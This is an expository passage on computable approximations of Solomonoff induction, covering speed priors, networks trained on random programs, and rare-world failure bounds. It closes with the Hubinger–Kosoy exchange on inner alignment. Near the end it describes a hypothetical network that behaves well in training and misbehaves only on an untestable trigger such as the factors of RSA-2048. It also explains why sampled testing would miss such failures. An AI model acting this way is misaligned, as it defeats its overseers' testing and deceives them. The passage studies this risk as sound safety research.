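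In 2016, Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that Schmidhuber's speed prior learns deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time, but they left open how well it predicts random sources. Their own variant, which penalizes a program's length once rather than twice, also learns random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. A speed prior can still be slow to compute. The best general upper bound they found on the time needed to compute their variant was doubly exponential in the length of the data.

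A simpler approach is to limit the search. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) defines a computable version of the Solomonoff prior that includes only programs of at most $L$ bits, stops each one after $s$ steps, and limits the output to $n$ symbols. As the three limits grow, its values rise towards those of the Solomonoff prior.

A length limit affects deterministic and stochastic hypotheses differently. A deterministic program, as defined here, includes all the random bits it reads. Suppose $L$ is 1,000 and the data are 2,000 flips of a fair coin. There are fewer than $2^{1{,}001}$ programs and $2^{2{,}000}$ possible strings, so almost certainly no program prints the data, and the prior gives the data probability zero. If the designer limits the length of stochastic hypotheses instead, the fair-coin hypothesis needs only a few bits and remains in the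 prior for any number of flips. A designer who keeps the tape can avoid the problem by limiting the length of the code but not of the random input.

A predictor with limited computing time still has regret of at most about the length of a hypothesis's code, relative to any hypothesis it includes. But the limit may exclude every hypothesis that resembles our physics, because simulating a universe takes so many steps. A speed prior has the same difficulty because it penalizes slow programs. The penalty for a program that takes $10^{30}$ steps is about 100 bits, which is more than the 30 to 40 bits that simulators in another universe would save by Xu's figures, but a plain simulation of our own universe would also incur a large penalty. The leading hypothesis would probably be some faster program that predicts well without describing the world, and its mistakes could follow a pattern nobody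 intended.

### Approximations that never agree

Critics of Solomonoff induction object that its prior depends on the universal machine. Supporters often reply that any two Solomonoff priors will almost surely converge on the same predictions. That reply doesn't hold for the computable approximations that supporters offer in answer to a second objection, that nobody can compute the prior.

Putnam's argument shows that every computable prior whose probabilities add up to one gives some computable infinite sequence probability zero. Two approximations can rule out different sequences in this way, and then their predictions may never converge, even on the same data. As a crude example, suppose one predictor gives all its prior weight to a fair coin, while another splits its weight equally between the coin and "all zeros". If the data are all zeros, the first gives another 0 a probability of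 1/2 forever. The second gives it a probability of more than 99.9999% after 20 observations.

One could accept only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero. They would then all rule out the same computable sequences from the start. This is a stronger assumption than computability, and Solomonoff's theory was attractive in large part because it avoided such assumptions.

How much this matters depends on which sequences an approximation misses. A predictor with cut-offs misses only sequences that require a longer program or more time than it allows. Many of these are contrived, but they also include the data from any world that contains the predictor and reacts to its forecasts, because running that world takes at least as long as running the predictor. Different approximations may therefore disagree indefinitely about the worlds that caused the problem of self-reference.

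### Networks trained on random programs

Neural networks are a practical way to approximate the mixture without adding up the programs one by one. Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs on a small universal machine and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. With enough data and a capable enough network, the predictions that score best in this training are those of the Bayesian mixture over the programs.

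They first tested the method on data for which an algorithm called context tree weighting calculates the exact answer. In this data, the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits, the largest Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) and the largest LSTM (an older type) both matched the algorithm. On sequences of 1,024 bits, four times the training length, the Transformers failed to generalize, while the LSTMs did best.

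The universal data came from programs in a language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps, and up to 256 symbols of its output were kept. Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions here, so the networks were compared with a loose bound based on the lengths of the programs that produced the data. The networks did better than the bound without seeing the programs, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. The networks' regret rose with the length of the underlying program, as expected from the theory.

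Training on universal data also transferred to 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, where it made transformers slightly more accurate. These results show that networks can learn to average over many hypotheses. They don't show that the networks are universal predictors, which Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee.

A predictor that does well on average can also do very poorly in particular worlds. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose expected log loss exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most $\eta$ bits over the whole sequence. In a world of prior weight $w$, its total squared error can exceed the mixture's by at most an amount proportional to $\eta/w$, and they prove that this bound is tight up to a constant factor. If $\eta = 0.01$ and $w = 2^{-20}$, the mixture's total error is at most about 14, while the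 predictor's could be in the thousands.

Their proof constructs a predictor that fails after a rare beginning:

1. Choose a beginning to which the mixture gives a probability of $2^{-20}$, but which is certain to occur in one deterministic world.
2. Copy the mixture's predictions everywhere else. After this beginning, predict 1/2 for each of the next 10,485 bits of that world's sequence.
3. Each change costs at most one bit, but only when this beginning occurs, so the average cost is less than 0.01 bits.
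4. In the chosen world, the beginning always occurs, and each of the 10,485 predictions adds 1/2 to the squared error. The total is about 5,200.

The extra error, averaged over all worlds by their prior weights, is at most about 0.007, so an ordinary test on randomly chosen worlds would hardly detect it. Li and Teng show that designers can protect an important family of worlds by giving it a larger share of the training data. If the family makes up 1% of the data, the factor $1/w$ becomes 100, however rare the family was originally.

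### What gradient descent selects

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its error. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, like Christiano, modelled gradient descent as prediction with the single best model under some kind of simplicity prior. Because the search is local, it finds whichever good network is easiest to reach. Hubinger therefore doubted that gradient descent could supply the ranked list of models that Cohen's cautious imitator needs.

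Kosoy expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian reasoning, in the sense that it learns from a reasonable number of examples relative to some rich prior. She suggested finding several plausible models by training from different random weights or by adding noise to the training. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that larger networks may differ even less. If the networks all make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

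Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments suggest that both descriptions can be partly right. Gradient descent produced a single network whose predictions matched those of a mixture over many sources. Selecting one network therefore need not cause the large errors of an agent that follows one hypothesis about its data. But a mixture inside a network is much less useful for safety, because the designer can't easily list its hypotheses or tell when they disagree.

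Kosoy also proposed training a network entirely on artificial worlds, drawn from a simplicity prior with limited computing resources, and rewarding it for asking for help when it is unsure. If the real world resembles another draw from the same prior, testing the network in $n$ artificial worlds should reduce the chance of failure to roughly $1/n$. She acknowledged that the simplest form of this proposal would take too many resources to be practical.

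Hubinger objected that a network could behave well throughout training and misbehave only on a signal that training can't reproduce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Kosoy answered that the network couldn't tell the real world from the artificial ones if all of them came from the same prior. Hubinger doubted that this assumption could hold for any competitive system, since even internet text would reveal a lot about the system's situation.

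The rare beginning in Li and Teng's proof raises a further difficulty even if Kosoy's assumption holds. A network can be almost perfect on average and still fail in a world with a prior weight of $2^{-40}$. Testers sampling worlds at random from the prior would need about a trillion draws to expect to see that world once.
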